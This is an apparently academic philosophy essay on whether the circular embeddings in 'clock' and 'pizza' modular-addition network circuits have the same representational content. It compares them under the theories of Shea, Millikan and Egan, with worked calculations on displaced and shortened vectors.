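The clock's frozen embedding table is less of a problem for Shea's theory than for Millikan's, because Shea allows a system to exploit a correspondence that arose by chance. For example, a repeating ten-stage cycle of brain activity might happen to match ten stages in a plant's life, and an animal could then use the brain cycle to work out the timing of the plant's stages. A clock circuit can likewise exploit a circle that developed in a different network.

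The individual vectors have the same correlations in both networks. E(3) occurs when the input number is 3. On a 12-hour face, it raises the probability that the answer will be three more than the other number from 1/12 to 1 in a clock, and to slightly less than 1 in a pizza that fails on opposite numbers. If we don't know the other number, all twelve answers are still equally likely. These correlations help to explain the right answers in both circuits, and for the same reason. So E(3) represents the same number in both, and any difference in content must come from the relations among the vectors.

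### Which relations each reader uses

When the network adds 10 and 3, the vectors at 300° and 90° occur together. One relation between them is the 150° separation from the first to the second, which corresponds to a difference of five steps between the numbers. Another is the position of the line that bisects the angle between them. Here the line lies at 15°, which happens exactly when the two numbers add up to 1.

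A clock is sensitive to the bisecting line but not to the separation. If we turn one vector forward by 30° and the other back by 30°, the separation changes by 60°, but the sum of the angles stays the same, so the clock computes the same point. A pizza is sensitive to both, because the direction of its average depends on the bisecting line and the length depends on the separation.

Both circuits are sensitive to the bisecting line, which supports the view that they rely on the same correspondence between adding numbers and adding angles. The clock adds the angles directly and the pizza works through half their total, but neither method would work without this correspondence.

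Shea's rough test for whether a system exploits a correspondence is to make the correspondence more or less accurate and see how much the system's performance changes. Suppose we move the vector for 3 from 90° to 100°. For 10 + 3, both circuits now compute an angle of 40° instead of 30°, and the nearest answer is still 1. If we move the vector to 110°, both compute 50° and wrongly output 2. With exact doubling, an error in an embedding's angle has the same effect on the computed angle in a pizza as in a clock.

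Someone who thinks the circuits exploit different relations could reply that composing rotations and bisecting a chord, the straight line between two points on a circle, are different geometrical operations. The clock relies on equal turns. The turn from 12 to 3 is the same as the turn from 10 to 1, so we can find 1 from the first turn and the position of 10. The pizza relies on a point being midway between two others. For p = 59, the number midway between 10 and 3 is 36, because it takes 26 steps to go from 10 to 36 and another 26 to go from 36 to 3. With k = 1, the bisecting line for 10 and 3 passes through the point for 36. The circle could therefore represent equal steps in the clock and betweenness in the pizza.

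A number x is midway between a and b when the step from a to x equals the step from x to b, so betweenness is a special case of equal steps. When p is odd, we can also define equal steps using betweenness. The step from 0 to a equals the step from b to c exactly when the number midway between 0 and c is also midway between a and b. A circle that matches the numbers in one of these respects therefore matches them in the other.

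This doesn't settle the matter, because Shea's theory depends on which correspondence a system exploits, not only on which ones exist. On a 12-hour face, where p is even, every pair of hours has a sum but not always a single midpoint. No hour is midway between 10 and 3, and two hours, 1 and 7, are midway between 10 and 4. A pizza circuit still adds 10 and 3 correctly, so it can't depend on a number lying midway between them. It uses the direction of the bisecting line, whether or not that line passes through a number. This weakens the claim that the pizza's circle represents betweenness among numbers.

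### Whether the pizza exploits the separation

The most obvious difference in how the two circuits respond to relations among the vectors is that the pizza is sensitive to their separation. The separation corresponds to a − b and affects the logits systematically through the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. If the pizza exploited this correspondence, the circle would represent differences between numbers in the pizza but not in the clock.

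However, the task depends only on the sum. The factor explains why a pizza with one circle makes mistakes, which is a reason to treat it as a side effect. If we removed the factor by giving every average the same length, a pizza with exact arithmetic would find the same sums with larger margins.

Partner circles complicate this argument, because explaining why they help with opposite numbers requires mentioning the separation. But the explanation need not mention the difference between the numbers, since no later step needs that difference. Partner circles make the logits depend less on a − b, the opposite of what we would expect if the network needed it.

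A different task would change the result. Shea discusses experiments in which people judge how similar two objects are, and he supposes that they do so by using the distance between two patterns of brain activity. If so, that distance represents similarity. If we trained a pizza network to report both the sum of its two numbers and how far apart they are, it could use the length of the average in the same way. The separation between vectors would then represent the difference between the numbers, which a network trained only to add does not need.

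### Organised families and structural representations

The separation has no content, which raises the question of whether any relation among the vectors does. In *Organized representations forming a computationally useful processing structure*, Shea (2023) distinguishes three ways a group of vehicles can represent. In a structural representation, a relation between the parts has content, as the distance between two points on a map does. In an organised family, a systematic rule gives similar vehicles similar contents, but the similarity itself doesn't represent anything. In a nominal system, each vehicle has its own content and similarities between vehicles don't matter.

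Shea illustrates a nominal system with Paul Revere's lanterns, which signalled the arrival of the British army in the American Revolution. One lantern meant that the army was coming by land, and two meant by sea. If the brightness of a single lantern had instead shown the size of the army, the signals would have formed an organised family. A bright signal would have meant a large army, but nobody would have needed to compare two signals.

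Shea also describes a simple circuit that adds. The firing rates of two neurons represent two quantities, and a third neuron fires at the sum of their rates. He classes the firing rates as organised but not structural, because the third neuron responds to the two rates and the relation between them has no content of its own.

An adding network is very similar. Each number selects a vector from the circle, and the reader uses the angles of both vectors. By Shea's standard, the circle is an organised family in both the clock and the pizza. If equal turns and betweenness are only features of how the readers combine the vectors, the difference between these two features doesn't give the circles different contents.

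The bisecting line makes this classification less secure. Its position is a relation between two vectors, both readers are sensitive to it, and it corresponds to a sum, which matters to the task. It therefore seems exploitable under Shea's 2018 conditions, read literally. The neurons raise the same problem, since two rates that add up to 13 correspond to quantities that add up to 13. Shea could reply, as he does for the neurons, that processing uses the two values separately and that their sum is first represented in the resulting state. But even if we rejected this reply and called the circle a structural representation, the same relation would have the same content in both networks.

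Shea argues in his reply to the psychologist Randy Gallistel that we should distinguish the structure of a computation from the structure of a representation. A computation can depend on a regularity that none of its states represents. Both circuits depend on the fact that adding angles matches adding numbers, but neither has a state that represents this fact, and no later step could use it as a premise.

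Shea describes several advantages of organisation, only some of which apply to the circle. An organised family extends to new cases and tolerates errors, because a small error produces a content close to the right one. That is useful to a bee that flies in nearly the right direction, but an adding network gains nothing from a slightly wrong answer. On a circle with frequency 17, a small error would not even produce a nearby number. The circle's main advantage is the one Shea's paper adds to the list, namely that organised vehicles can carry out useful computations by interacting.

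Whether a family of representations counts as organised can depend on the circuit that reads it. For a circuit that had memorised every sum, the same circle would be a nominal system. So Shea's theory allows use to affect how the circle represents, but clock and pizza circuits both use the angles, so they do not differ in this respect.

Artiga doubts that exploiting a correspondence is what makes structural representations special. He compares five definitions, each stricter than the last. One requires only that the system uses a match between relations to succeed. By this definition, a bee's learned association between yellow and nectar is a structural representation. The circle probably is too, in both networks, because both fail if we move its points out of order. A stricter definition, which Artiga attributes to Shea, also requires some component to be sensitive to the relation between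 vehicles.

Artiga objects that even simple detectors exploit a correspondence in a broad sense. If stricter definitions pick out better examples of representation, the reason may be their added requirements, such as sensitivity to relations, and not the correspondence. He also doubts that the added features regularly occur together, as they should if structural representations are a natural kind.

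Shea's book contains part of an answer. Correspondences are common, but he regards it as a considerable achievement for a system to have one between a relation it can detect and a relation that matters for its task. The pizza circuit supports this view. It is sensitive to the separation between vectors, which matches the difference between numbers, but we have no good reason to say that the separation represents the difference, so sensitivity alone doesn't give a relation content. Artiga's doubt about a natural kind is harder to answer. Shea comes closest to replying when he gives organised families a separate role, so that his theory of content does not depend on every useful system being like a map.

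### What the next state represents

The two circuits differ more clearly one step later, after the network has combined the two embeddings. On a 12-hour face, six unordered pairs add up to 1. The clock circuit computes the same point for all six, but the pizza circuit's averages differ from pair to pair.

| Numbers | Steps apart | Clock's result | Direction of pizza's average | Length of pizza's average |
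|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 1 | 1 | 30°, length 1 | 15° | 0.966 |
| 11 and 2 | 3 | 30°, length 1 | 15° | 0.707 |
| 10 and 3 | 5 | 30°, length 1 | 15° | 0.259 |
| 9 and 4 | 5 | 30°, length 1 | 195° | 0.259 |
| 8 and 5 | 3 | 30°, length 1 | 195° | 0.707 |
| 7 and 6 | 1 | 30°, length 1 | 195° | 0.966 |

The clock's result correlates perfectly with the sum and carries no other information about the pair. This correlation directly explains why the network gives the right answer, so on Shea's theory the clock's state represents that the sum is 1.

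In the pizza circuit, the direction of the average correlates with the sum of the inputs, and its length correlates with their separation. But a correlation can fix content only if it helps explain the network's success, and the correlation with the separation doesn't. That leaves the direction, which we could interpret as representing either the sum or half the sum.

The reasoning that Shea applied to ALCOVE favours saying that the average represents half the sum. Doubling then produces the sum, and each processing step matches a step in the arithmetic. If the average already represented the sum, the doubling step would compute nothing new. For p = 59, the half-sum is a number on the circle, such as 36 for 10 + 3. For p = 12, it can fall between two numbers, so we would have to say that the average represents a position in half-steps.

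In networks with several circles, a short average contributes little to the final logits and is also most affected by noise. One could therefore argue that the length represents how reliable each circle is for the current pair. This is the best case for giving the length some content, but a short vector has a small effect on any later weighted sum even if it represents nothing. To show that the network exploits the length as a sign of reliability, we would need evidence that, at its actual noise level, it does better with these varying lengths than it would if a researcher made them all equal.

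The two kinds of state are also organised differently. In a clock with p = 59, the results for neighbouring sums are about 0.106 apart on a circle of radius 1. In a pizza, each of the 59 sums has a pair of nearly opposite numbers whose average lies within 0.027 of the centre. Two averages can therefore be very close together but belong to very different sums. The rule that gives an average its content depends on its direction from the centre, not on its position.

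In the side-by-side networks, the state after the first layer differs from those in both the clock and the pizza, because it can preserve both numbers and their order. But all of these states are computed from the circle, so the differences between them don't show that the circle itself has a different content.

### Egan's objections

Choosing between the sum and half the sum depends heavily on judgements about which explanation is better. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, argues that such judgements make Shea's theory less objective than he intends. Her example is again the frog, whose inner state correlates with flies, with small dark moving things and with nutritious flying objects. Shea prefers nutritious objects because they explain the frog's success directly. Egan replies that the correlations are equally real and that the frog exploits them all. An explanation that mentions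 nutrition is simpler if we have already described the task as getting nutrients, but in her view this reflects what theorists find convenient. She makes the same objection to Shea's way of choosing between structural correspondences.

Shea answers that the choice depends on causes. Eating something nutritious helps a frog survive, and its being black does not. He compares this to weighing objects on a scale, which responds to their mass rather than their volume, even though heavier objects may also tend to be larger. For states earlier in the processing, he looks for conditions that jointly make the final condition more likely, in a way that matches how the states cause one another.

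This reply is convincing for frogs but harder to apply to arithmetic. The causes in training are the input tokens, the network's weights and the token labelled correct. The number three itself isn't one of these causes, and they leave open whether E(3) represents the number or only the token. This uncertainty is the same for clock and pizza circuits, so it doesn't affect the comparison between their circles.

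Egan's objection does affect the pizza's average. We could say that the average represents half the sum and that the next step doubles it. We could also say that the average represents the sum in one format and that the next step converts it to another, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the figure but not the temperature. Both descriptions fit the processing, and the causes are identical on both. I think the objection succeeds here, because the only reason to prefer half the sum is that it makes the step more informative to us. The average and the clock's result are clearly different states with different correlations, but it is less clear that they have different contents.

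Egan also argues that we don't need content to explain success. She thinks that once we know which states correlate with which conditions, how the system processes those states and what it achieves, calling the states representations adds only a convenient gloss. In his book, Shea treats this as a dispute about a label, but Egan denies that it is merely verbal.

Shea later replied that correlations can explain how a system reliably produces an outcome, but not why the outcome counts as a success. Explaining that also requires the history that stabilised the outcome, so content depends on both the correlations and the history. In an adding network, though, we can describe this history without mentioning content. Training changed the weights until the token marked as correct received the highest logit, and this already determines what counts as a success. Shea's reply shows that correlations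 alone are not enough, but not that we need to add content once we have included the training history.

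## Judging whether a difference in use is a difference in content

Cummins, Millikan and Shea disagree about what gives the circle its content, but on the most natural reading of each theory, the circle has the same content in clock and pizza circuits. Someone who thinks that use matters in some other way could reject all three theories. We therefore need a rule for telling when a difference in use changes content, and we should draw it from cases unrelated to addition so that we don't assume the answer. Shea discusses several signals that have more than one use, and he gives some of them two contents and others only one.

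### Signals with two contents

Shea takes an example from Stegmann (2009) in which a chicken that sees a predator makes a distinctive call. Other chickens hear the call and avoid the predator. The predator hears it too and can abandon the hunt, because the chicken has seen it and could easily escape. Both audiences benefit from responding to the call, but the other chickens rely on there being a predator nearby, while the predator relies on the chicken having noticed it.

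Suppose a chicken calls at a harmless shadow while a fox it hasn't seen is standing behind it. The other chickens hide, rightly, because there is a predator nearby. The fox gives up a hunt that would have succeeded. The call is correct for the chickens and incorrect for the fox, which is a good reason to say that it has two contents.

Something similar can happen inside one animal. A nervous system often sends the same signal to the muscles and to the senses, which use it to account for the animal's own movement. Biologists call this corollary discharge. According to Shea, the signal is both an instruction to the motor system to move in a certain way and a report to the perceptual system that the animal is moving in that way. If something holds the animal still, the instruction is not carried out and the report is false.

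The worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, provides a simple example. Pressure at its front end triggers a balancing reflex, which would get in the way when the worm pushes itself forward, so the signal that drives the worm forward also cancels the reflex. Shea admits that the signal might instead carry two instructions, one to move and one to suppress the reflex. He also allows that animals that make a separate copy of the motor signal may have two vehicles, each with one content.

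### One content with several uses

People can judge whether they heard more tones than they saw dots. There is good evidence that they do this with a common register in the parietal cortex, whose activity rises with the number of items of any kind. Shea imagines paying people to report how many things they have just seen by pressing a button that many times, and how many tones they have just heard by moving a slider. He says the register represents number in both cases, rather than a number of visible objects when it controls the button and a number of tones when it controls the slider. On his account, a separate state records the kind of item. This explains how people can compare tones with dots.

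If the register's activity is too high, the person presses the button too many times or moves the slider too far. Both are the same mistake, because the register's state represents more items than there were. That state can't be correct when it controls the button presses but incorrect when it controls the slider.

A state can also keep its content while the system isn't using it. Mante and colleagues (2013) showed macaques a screen of moving red and green dots. A cue signalled whether the monkey should judge the more common colour or the main direction of motion, and the monkey answered by moving its eyes to one side. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex carried information about both colour and motion on every trial, but only the cued property had much effect on the choice.

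In Shea's view, these neurons represent both motion and colour on every trial. He rejects the alternative, that they represent only the property the monkey is judging, because it ignores the difference that the same neural activity makes on trials where the monkey judges the other property. The neurons' content therefore depends on everything the system has learned to do with their activity, not just on how it is using that activity at the moment.

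### A decision procedure

We can decide between the three possible answers (different contents, one content processed differently, or no shared vehicle) by asking two questions:

1. Do both readers depend on the same properties of the vector? If they don't, the networks may not share a vehicle.
2. Could the same vector be correct for one reader and incorrect for the other? If it could, it has different contents for them. If it couldn't, it has one content, and the readers only process it differently.

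Here a vector is correct for a reader if the condition that explains the reader's past success holds on this occasion. Cummins would reject this definition because he thinks success cannot define correctness. But he already gives matching circles the same content, so this disagreement doesn't change the result.

The question about correctness does not always favour a single content. In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, a review of Egan's book, Orlandi (2026) points out that an aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge. Suppose a climber uses one as an altimeter and a forecaster uses it to measure air pressure. If a storm lowers the pressure, the forecaster's reading is correct but the climber's altitude reading is too high. But if two climbers do different sums with the same altitude reading, any error in the reading is an error for both of them.

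Clock and pizza circuits resemble the two climbers. Both succeed because the vector at 90° occurs when the input is 3. If that vector occurs when the input is 4, it is incorrect for both circuits. A pizza circuit with one circle also fails on opposite numbers such as 3 and 9, but in that case the embeddings are correct and the circuit loses the sum when it averages them.

### One circle with two readers

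Shea's cases differ importantly from ours because the chicken makes one call to two audiences and the number register belongs to one brain. The clock and the pizza are separate networks, so no single vector has both uses. Even if a researcher copies the embedding table from one network to the other, we are comparing two copies of a vector.

Separate systems can give the same mark different contents. Shea mentions the word "barn", which means a farm building in English and a child in Swedish. Its content differs because the two groups of speakers use it to talk about different things. The numeral 3, by contrast, means the same in both languages. Even if the clock and the pizza are like two languages, their vector for 3 is like the numeral, because the two circuits don't use it to stand for different numbers.

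A network in which both circuits read the same circular embedding would be closer to Shea's cases. It would have one embedding table and two branches, one that multiplies coordinates and one that averages the vectors. An extra input would select which branch supplies the answer, like the cue that determined which property the monkeys were to judge. A researcher would train the table and both branches together on the same sums.

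This design would remove several doubts about the comparison. Frequencies, axes and vector lengths would match automatically. Both branches would influence the table during training, so neither would merely be using a table that developed for the other. The design would also make it harder to defend the claim that use changes content, because the vector for 3 would need either to have two contents at once or to change its content with the cue. Shea's treatment of the number register counts against two contents, and his treatment of the monkeys counts against a change with the cue.

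The networks that Zhong and colleagues trained with intermediate attention rates come closest to this design. But these networks have no cue or separate branches, and Zhong and colleagues did not show that any of them uses one circle in both ways.

A network with both readers could also compare the answers from its two branches. This matters on a stricter view of representation. *Meaning from matching* (Mamak and Miłkowski, 2025) argues that a representational mechanism must respond to whether its information is accurate, for example by checking whether several sources agree. An ordinary clock or pizza adds up the logits from its circles without checking whether they agree, so it would probably not qualify. It is less clear that comparing the two branches would detect the errors that matter, as the following calculations show.

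### Moving a vector and shortening it

We calculated what each reader would do with a faulty vector by applying the ideal formulas to a 12-hour face with one circle, k = 1 and exact doubling. We did not measure this in trained networks. We start from 10 + 3 = 1, with the vector for 10 at 300° and the vector for 3 at 90°.

Suppose a fault moves the vector for 10 to 330°, where 11 belongs. The clock circuit adds 330° and 90° to get 60°, the position of 2. The pizza circuit's average is now at 30°, and doubling this also gives 60°. Both circuits output 2, which would be correct if the first number were 11.

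Now suppose the vector for 10 stays at 300° but has half its normal length, which makes it (0.25, −0.433). The clock's identities give

0.25 × 0 − (−0.433) × 1 = 0.433 and −0.433 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25.

The result, (0.433, 0.25), still lies at 30°, so the clock's output is still 1. In Zhong and colleagues' clock formula, every term contains exactly one coordinate of the first vector, so halving that vector halves all the logits and doesn't change their order.

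The pizza's average is (0.125, 0.284), which lies at about 66° instead of 15°. Doubling gives about 132°, and the nearest number is 4, at 120°. The cruder doubling with absolute values also gives 4.

The table shows what happens when the faulty vector for 10 meets other numbers.

| Second number | Correct sum | Moved to 11's place: clock | Moved to 11's place: pizza | Halved: clock | Halved: pizza |
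|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | No answer | 3 | 12 |

Moving the first number's vector to 11's place on the circle makes both circuits go wrong as if that number were 11. The pizza circuit gives no answer when the second number is 5, but it would also fail on a genuine 11 + 5, because 11 and 5 are opposite each other on the circle.

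Shea argues that if representations are real states of a system, an error in one should cause later errors that make sense given what it misrepresents. The moved vector causes such errors in both circuits, and in both they make sense if the vector misrepresents 10 as 11. This is good evidence that the two readers give the vector the same content.

In the pizza, by contrast, the halved vector acts like a 10 when the second number is 11, like an 11 when the second number is 12, and like a 1 when the second number is 3. No single number explains all the mistakes, so it would be misleading to say that the pizza misrepresents 10 as something else. It is better to say that the fault has damaged the vehicle. If we halve the vector for the first number in every sum, a pizza with one circle gets only 36 of the 144 ordered pairs right, while a clock gets them all right.

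Suppose a network has both a clock circuit and a pizza circuit reading the same embedding. If the vector for 10 were half its normal length, the two circuits would give different answers to 10 + 3. If the vector were in 11's place, they would give the same wrong answer. Comparing their answers would therefore detect the damaged vehicle (the shortened vector) but not the false content (10 represented as 11).

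### Whether the readers use different vehicles

The length test is the best argument that the networks do not share a vehicle. Shea identifies vehicles by those of their intrinsic properties that matter to processing. The clock's answer depends on a vector's direction but, when there is only one circle, not on its length. The pizza's answer also depends on the vector's length relative to the other vector's, so halving both doesn't change it. By this criterion, the clock's vehicle is a direction and the pizza's is a direction together with a relative length. The networks would then have different vehicles even if their embedding tables were identical.

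Shea's distinction between vehicles and syntactic types gives another way to describe this. A syntactic type is a group of vehicles that a system processes in the same way and that therefore share a content. The word "barn" is one vehicle that belongs to different syntactic types in English and Swedish. Similarly, a full-length and a half-length vector at 300° belong to the same type for the clock but not for the pizza. On this description, the networks still share a vehicle but sort possible vehicles differently.

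Neither description gives the circle two contents. Vehicles of the same syntactic type must have the same content, but vehicles of different types can share one, as "3" and "three" do. Shea's suggestion that different vehicles should usually have different contents applies to alternative states at one stage of processing, such as the vectors for 3 and 4 in one embedding table. He accepts that the visual system contains several representations of the same object's location. If the clock and the pizza have different vehicles, the original question was wrong to assume a shared one, but both vehicles could still represent 3.

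The length test is also doubtful evidence of a difference in vehicles, because an ideal circle contains no half-length vectors. Two vending machines might recognise the same coin, one by its weight and the other by its diameter. They would accept all the same genuine coins and differ only on some fakes. That difference would matter to an engineer, but it doesn't give the coin a different value in each machine.

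I think merely possible vectors should count when we describe a circuit but not when we identify its vehicles. We can learn how a reader works by intervening to create unusual vectors. But the vector for 3 is useful because it differs from the vectors for the other eleven numbers, and if all twelve have the same length, they differ only in direction. Equal length is then a background condition, as it was on Millikan's theory.

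Mace's *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* discusses four conditions that Shea proposed in 2007 for comparing vehicles across networks, and they support this view. A way of classifying vehicles should identify a property that the network's mechanism uses to do its task, ignore the details of particular weights and activations, allow different networks trained on the same task to share vehicles, and help explain how the networks handle new inputs. Classifying vectors by their position on a circle of a given frequency meets all four conditions for both the clock and the pizza. Adding vector length helps explain how the pizza works but makes the classification harder to share across networks.

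In trained networks, however, the vectors do differ in length. Zhong and colleagues describe the embeddings as approximately circular, and their circularity score doesn't guarantee equal lengths, since an ellipse can get a perfect score. Either reader could correct an ellipse in its first weighted sums, so an ellipse is not a serious problem. Irregular differences between vectors are harder to correct, and a pizza can be extremely sensitive to them. We calculate that if p = 59 and two numbers are as nearly opposite as possible, a pizza with one circle gives the wrong answer when one vector is as little as 0.14 per cent longer than the other. A difference of 1 per cent moves the answer about three places round the circle.

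Other circles would usually correct these mistakes, so the mistakes may not affect the network's final answers. But they do mean that someone who identifies vehicles by what actually affects processing can't treat length as irrelevant in a trained pizza circuit. The effects of a slightly long vector, like those of a half-length one, nevertheless depend on the other number, so its length doesn't make it represent a different number.

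### Content as a gloss on the computation

So far we have assumed there is a fact about what the circle represents. Egan thinks the facts do not determine a single content. Her *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* uses the example of a physical system that adds. One mapping, which she calls the realization function, groups the system's physical states into vehicles. Another, the interpretation function, assigns numbers to the vehicles. The system adds if the states that stand for 2 and 3 cause it to enter the state that stands for 5, and likewise for other numbers.

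Egan separates the theory of such a system from the "gloss" that researchers put on it. The theory includes the mathematical function the system computes, its algorithm, its internal structures and how those structures correlate with the environment. The gloss is an informal description in terms of content. For example, a vision scientist might describe a state as representing an edge in order to connect the mechanism with the ability to see, which the scientist wanted to explain. The gloss can also help researchers follow information through a system, or stand in for parts of a theory that they haven't yet worked out.

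On Egan's account, with the same embedding table, the clock and the pizza map the same vectors to the same numbers and compute the same function (apart from the pizza's failures on opposite numbers). They use different algorithms, and Egan counts algorithms as part of the theory, so the difference between the circuits is real. A teacher might still say that the vector for 3 means "turn three steps" in the clock and "the position of 3" in the pizza. Egan could accept both descriptions as useful for explaining the algorithms without concluding that the vectors really mean different things in the two circuits.

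Egan treats the numbers themselves similarly. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her book, she describes a motor system that subtracts vectors to guide a reaching hand, and says there is "little point in asking" whether its structures really represent those vectors. Researchers are justified in describing the system this way if the description captures how the system's causes and effects are organised.

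We can still use our decision procedure on this view, but only in a weaker form. Egan agrees that a gloss lets us divide a system's runs into accurate ones and mistakes. The same condition, that the first number is 3, divides the runs of both circuits in the same way, so one gloss fits both. But she would deny that this settles anything beyond which description is convenient.

Egan criticizes Shea for relying on theorists' preferences among explanations, and her criticism also applies to some of the cases from which we took the procedure. Shea gives the number register a single content partly because this offers a "more perspicuous explanation" of how people do their tasks. If Egan is right, that is a reason to describe the register this way but not evidence of a fact about its content. Her criticism applies less to the displacement test, because the pattern of wrong answers is the same however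 we explain it.

Orlandi doubts that assigning numbers to a system's states gives them content at all. Egan compares such assignments to measurement, in which we assign the number seven to an object with a mass of seven grams. That doesn't make the object's mass about the number seven, and mapping a vector to the number 3 may not make the vector about 3. This objection is especially serious for an adding network, because its task involves only numbers and the tokens that stand for them. If a mapping to numbers is not enough for content, the circle may have no content in either circuit.

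But Orlandi also rejects Egan's argument that, because we can't decide between several candidate contents, content must depend on our interests. Being unable to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing. Likewise, being unsure whether the vector for 3 represents a number or a token doesn't show that it represents nothing.

The philosopher Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, raises a different difficulty. An electronic gate whose output voltage is high whenever at least one of its two inputs is high computes OR if high means "true", but AND if low means "true", because its output is low only when both inputs are low. Shagrir describes two robot arms that use this gate. In one, a high voltage signals pressure on one side of the gripping surface, and OR explains the arm's movement. In the other, a low voltage signals pressure, and AND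 explains the movement.

The gate works the same way in both arms, so something outside it must determine which function it computes. Shagrir prefers the explanation that the voltages represent different things in the two arms. If so, Egan can't describe the computation first and add content afterwards as a gloss.

The gate supports the claim that content can depend on how a state connects to the world, because its mechanism stays the same while its connections to the sensors and the arm change. When the clock and pizza circuits share an embedding table, the mechanism differs but the connections to the input and output tokens stay the same. Rather than being a precedent for giving one circle two contents, the gate is therefore a reason to give the vector for 3 the same content in both circuits.

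### Whether vehicles are any more definite than content

Egan combines her view of content with realism about vehicles. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that this combination is unstable. Neuroscientists find a vehicle by looking for activity that correlates with something they take to be its content, such as a feature of an image. They then revise their ideas about the activity, the content and the function together, and may decide that the vehicle is the timing of a neuron's signals rather than their rate, or a group of neurons rather than one. Mace and Roskies conclude that if content depends on researchers' purposes, vehicles probably do too.

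Egan accepts in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that researchers need something to correlate the activity with. But she says that a feature of an image is one of the objective facts that help determine content, not the content itself. A guess about content may help a researcher discover a vehicle without being part of what makes it a vehicle.

The way researchers find circles in embedding tables supports her reply. Principal component analysis can reveal a ring of points without any information about which number each point belongs to. Researchers need the input labels to find the ring's frequency, but a label records only which token produced the vector, so they can use it without deciding whether the vector represents a token, a number or a turn.

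Mace and Roskies have a stronger case about which properties of the vector belong to the vehicle. In *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace distinguishes two problems. One is choosing between rival candidates for the vehicle, such as molecules, synapses and groups of neurons in the case of memory. This is difficult partly because researchers can't change one part of a brain while holding everything else fixed. They can in an artificial network, so the problem is much less severe there.

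The other problem is finding which properties belong to the vehicle, and full access to a network doesn't solve it. We know every value in the embedding vector, but we still have to decide whether the vehicle is its direction on one circle, its direction and length, or its position on all the circles together. Mace describes representations as having properties to which a later area of the brain is sensitive. Applying that description to the two circuits would favour including length in the pizza's vehicle but not in the clock's.

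Neuroscientists often deal with this problem by ignoring small variations so that they can find the same vehicle in different brains. Mace warns that this may remove details that matter to how the system represents. Similarly, if we classify vectors only by direction, we find the same vehicle in both networks but leave out length, which the pizza circuit needs to add correctly. If we include length, we describe the pizza circuit better, but the two networks may no longer share a vehicle. Mace accepts that the choice of vehicle depends partly on researchers' purposes. On that view, we could choose either classification, but the moved vector would still make both circuits answer as if 10 were 11.
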